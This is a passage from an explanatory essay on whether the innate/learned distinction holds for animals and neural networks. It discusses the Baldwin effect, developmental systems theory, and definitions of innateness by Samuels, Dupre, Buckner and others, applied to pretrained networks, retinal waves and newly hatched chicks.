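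Hinton and Nowlan also found that an ability is less likely to become innate if animals have so many trials that they nearly always learn it early in life, because being born with the right settings then gives them little advantage. Learning first helps selection find the solution, then weakens selection against the genes that leave it to be learned. They acknowledge that their problem is an extreme case. If real abilities are useful at every stage of their evolution, selection can build them up step by step, and the Baldwin effect matters much less.

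The third argument takes its premises from the simulation. Animals in one generation may have to learn what their descendants are born with, and the generations in between inherit part of the ability and learn the rest. So no ability is innate or learned by its nature. This doesn't show that the distinction fails for an individual, because at every point in the simulation each animal has some connections that its genes have set and some that it has to set for itself. Fontanari and Santos needed this difference to say whether the Baldwin effect had occurred.

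In real animals, the difference between innate and learned may be one of degree. Hinton and Nowlan suggest that a real gene could slightly change the probability of many connections instead of fixing one. An animal might then inherit a strong tendency to form a connection, which experience could still strengthen or reverse.

### Why genes and environment have no separate shares

Developmental systems theory objects to the distinction for a different reason. Dupre (2021), in *Empiricism, syntax, and ontogeny*, describes it as the view that organism and environment depend on each other so closely that we can't divide a trait into a part "in the genes" and a part the animal acquires. Genes do nothing without a cell, a body and suitable surroundings, and the same surroundings affect different animals differently.

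Suppose a plant's height is the product of a genetic factor of 3 and a soil factor of 4, so that it grows to 12 centimetres. Doubling either factor would double the height, and without either there would be no plant, so we can't say how many of the 12 centimetres came from the genes. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a newborn's visual system is innate, or to call pretraining 70 per cent evolution and 30 per cent childhood.

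We can still ask what a difference between two animals depends on. The burrows of two deer mouse species, for example, differ because of what the mice inherited. Dupre discusses the philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill's proposal to define innateness in this way, relative to one feature of the environment at a time. A child's vision is innate relative to the language spoken around her, because it develops the same way whatever the language is, but it isn't innate relative to whether her eyes are open in the first months.

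Dupre thinks this treats very different kinds of dependence alike. Every ability depends on food, but food doesn't teach an animal anything. He accepts that genes and environment are entangled as causes, but he distinguishes development that needs the environment only to proceed from development that copies patterns from it.

### Definitions that keep the distinction

Richard Samuels, a philosopher of cognitive science, defines an innate trait as one that no psychological process produced. On this view, a belief formed by seeing or reasoning isn't innate, but an ability that appears as nerve cells grow may be. Dupre reports John Collins's objection that getting a tattoo isn't a psychological process either, yet nobody considers tattoos innate. Samuels could limit his definition to psychological traits, but then "innate" would mean one thing for minds and another for bodies.

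Dupre raises a more important problem. In some theories of language, hearing a few sentences triggers one of a small number of grammars already available to the child. This is a psychological process, because the child has to perceive and represent the sentences. But the structure of the grammar comes from inside the child, which is what nativists claim.

He therefore proposes that a trait is innate to the extent that we can explain its structure without information from the environment in which it developed. He illustrates this with two simple systems that receive strings of letters. One detects patterns and reproduces them, so when it receives "ababab" it produces "ababab". The other repeats the first letter, so when it receives the same string it produces "aaaaaa". The environment causes both outputs, but only the first output reflects the pattern in the input.

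This definition allows for degrees, and it allows an innate trait to appear long after birth. *In Defense of Nativism* (Margolis and Laurence, 2013) describes a stage in which some English-speaking children ask questions like "What do you think what Cookie Monster eats?" They put the extra word only in certain places, and some languages, including German, have the same pattern. English-speaking adults don't talk like this, so the children can't be copying them. If Margolis and Laurence are right about the cause, the pattern is at least partly innate by Dupre's definition, even though it appears while the children are learning to talk.

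Margolis and Laurence think nativists and empiricists disagree about how rich and specialised the "acquisition base" is, their term for the psychological systems that make all learning possible and that no psychological process produced. Something has to explain why babies learn and rocks don't, and both sides usually accept that it is innate. They quote W. V. Quine, who wrote that even a behaviourist is "cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Nativism and empiricism are the ends of a scale, and someone can be a nativist about faces and an empiricist about cooking.

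This also means nativists can accept that people learn. A specialised system for faces would still have to learn each new face. Dupre thinks his definition explains why the number of specialised systems matters. If a separate system for language guides a child's learning, the nature of that system, as well as the sentences she hears, will help explain the grammar she ends up with.

Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, defends origin empiricism, the view that the mind's ideas originate in experience but that it can have innate abilities for working on them. He finds this view in John Locke and David Hume, who both relied on general faculties such as memory and imagination. The psychologist Gary Marcus describes an empiricist as someone who assumes no innate knowledge and attributes almost everything to experience. Buckner replies that hardly any empiricist has held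 such an extreme view.

He suggests judging how specialised a system is by the range of inputs it responds to. A detector that reacts only to flies is highly specialised, while a memory that can store anything is general. By this measure, an innate idea of an object is fairly general, because it applies to nearly everything we see. Buckner notes that core knowledge theorists propose only a handful of such ideas, and that moderate nativists and empiricists are therefore closer together than their labels suggest. Spelke and Garrido's group do disagree about hidden objects, but their disagreement is about one fairly general expectation, not whether the mind starts out blank.

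Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, applies the same distinction to machines and asks whether a system's initial state has features specific to particular subjects. Some researchers claim that human-level AI must be nativist. Long replies that they borrow their arguments from the study of children, who have to learn from limited evidence, while AI systems often have much more data. He also offers evolution as a counterexample to their claim, presumably because it produced human minds without starting from such features. He separately considers whether building knowledge in is practical. He sees advantages in both approaches but thinks learning from large amounts of data has been much more successful so far.

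Long's definition depends on which state counts as the initial one. A language model with random weights is an empiricist system. The same model after pretraining has detailed knowledge of English, French and computer code, so someone who takes that as the initial state would have to call it nativist.

### Three test cases

The next table applies these definitions to a pretrained network at the start of a conversation, a visual system tuned by retinal waves, and the newly hatched chick that recognised a partly hidden triangle.

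| Definition | Pretrained network | Visual system tuned by waves | Chick with the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate means in place before the individual's own learning | Innate if the individual begins with the conversation, learned if it begins with random weights | Innate only if tuning by waves doesn't count as learning | Innate unless the chick learned it during two days of seeing |
| Innate means not produced by a psychological process (Samuels) | Depends on whether pretraining is a psychological process | Probably innate | Innate unless the chick learned it by seeing |
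| Innate means not explained by information from the environment (Dupre) | Learned if the training text is part of the environment it developed in | Mostly innate | The triangle's shape is learned, but completing it is probably innate |
| How specialised is the starting equipment? (Margolis and Laurence, Buckner, Long) | Specialised if counted from the conversation, general if counted from random weights | A general way of learning, with a training signal made for vision | Unclear, since a general-purpose learner might do the same |

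We can't use any of the definitions to classify the pretrained network until we decide when its own history begins. To apply Samuels's definition, we have to decide whether adjusting weights to predict text is a psychological process. Someone who compares pretraining to childhood will probably say yes, and someone who compares it to natural selection will say no, so the definition can't settle their disagreement. Dupre's definition makes the decision easier to examine because it focuses on how information gets into the network. The text shaped the same weights that the network later uses, and the network reproduces many of the text's patterns. This is what Dupre means by a learned trait, unless we treat all of pretraining as the history of the network's ancestors.

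The definitions agree more about retinal waves than one might expect. Pandey and colleagues present their results as support for empiricism because the brain changes its connections in response to activity. But that activity comes from the body, so most of the resulting structure is innate by Dupre's definition. These views are compatible because the first describes how the brain changes and the second concerns where the information comes from. Buckner could also accept the result, since a readiness to detect edges is not an idea of any particular thing.

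Dupre's definition separates two parts of the chick's ability. The chick learned what a triangle looks like from the triangle in its cage. It had never seen one object hide another, so its surroundings apparently couldn't have taught it to treat the visible pieces as one whole. But this depends on whether the cage provided no relevant information, and parts of the triangle may, for example, have left the chick's view when it turned its head.

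Researchers can use neural networks to test how specialised the chick's starting equipment has to be. Pandey and colleagues report that transformers learned to recognise objects in simulations of the bare surroundings where experimenters had raised chicks, even when there was only one object. So a transformer, at least, doesn't need an innate idea of an object to recognise one. Recognising a partly hidden object is a harder task.

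An ability seen in human newborns also may not be the same one that adults have. Blumberg and Adolph point out that the cortex doesn't yet control a newborn's eye and head movements. When newborns look longer at one display, the brainstem produces the behaviour, so their looking may show little about the parts of the brain that adults use to think about objects. An expectation could then be innate in the brainstem and learned in the cortex, and anyone who calls it innate would have to say which part of the brain they mean.

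There is still a difference between innate and learned, because an individual that has to learn something differs from one that doesn't, even if its ancestors once had to learn it and its descendants won't. But nothing is innate or learned without qualification. To call an ability innate, one has to say whose learning counts, from what moment, and whether signals from the learner's own body count as experience.

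Biology largely settles when an individual animal begins. The animal inherits the results of natural selection through a fertilised egg, but mostly not what its parents learned. A network's history has no such break, because the network keeps using the weights that training adjusted. Whether V-JEPA's knowledge of objects counts as innate therefore depends on whether we compare its pretraining to evolution or to a child's learning.
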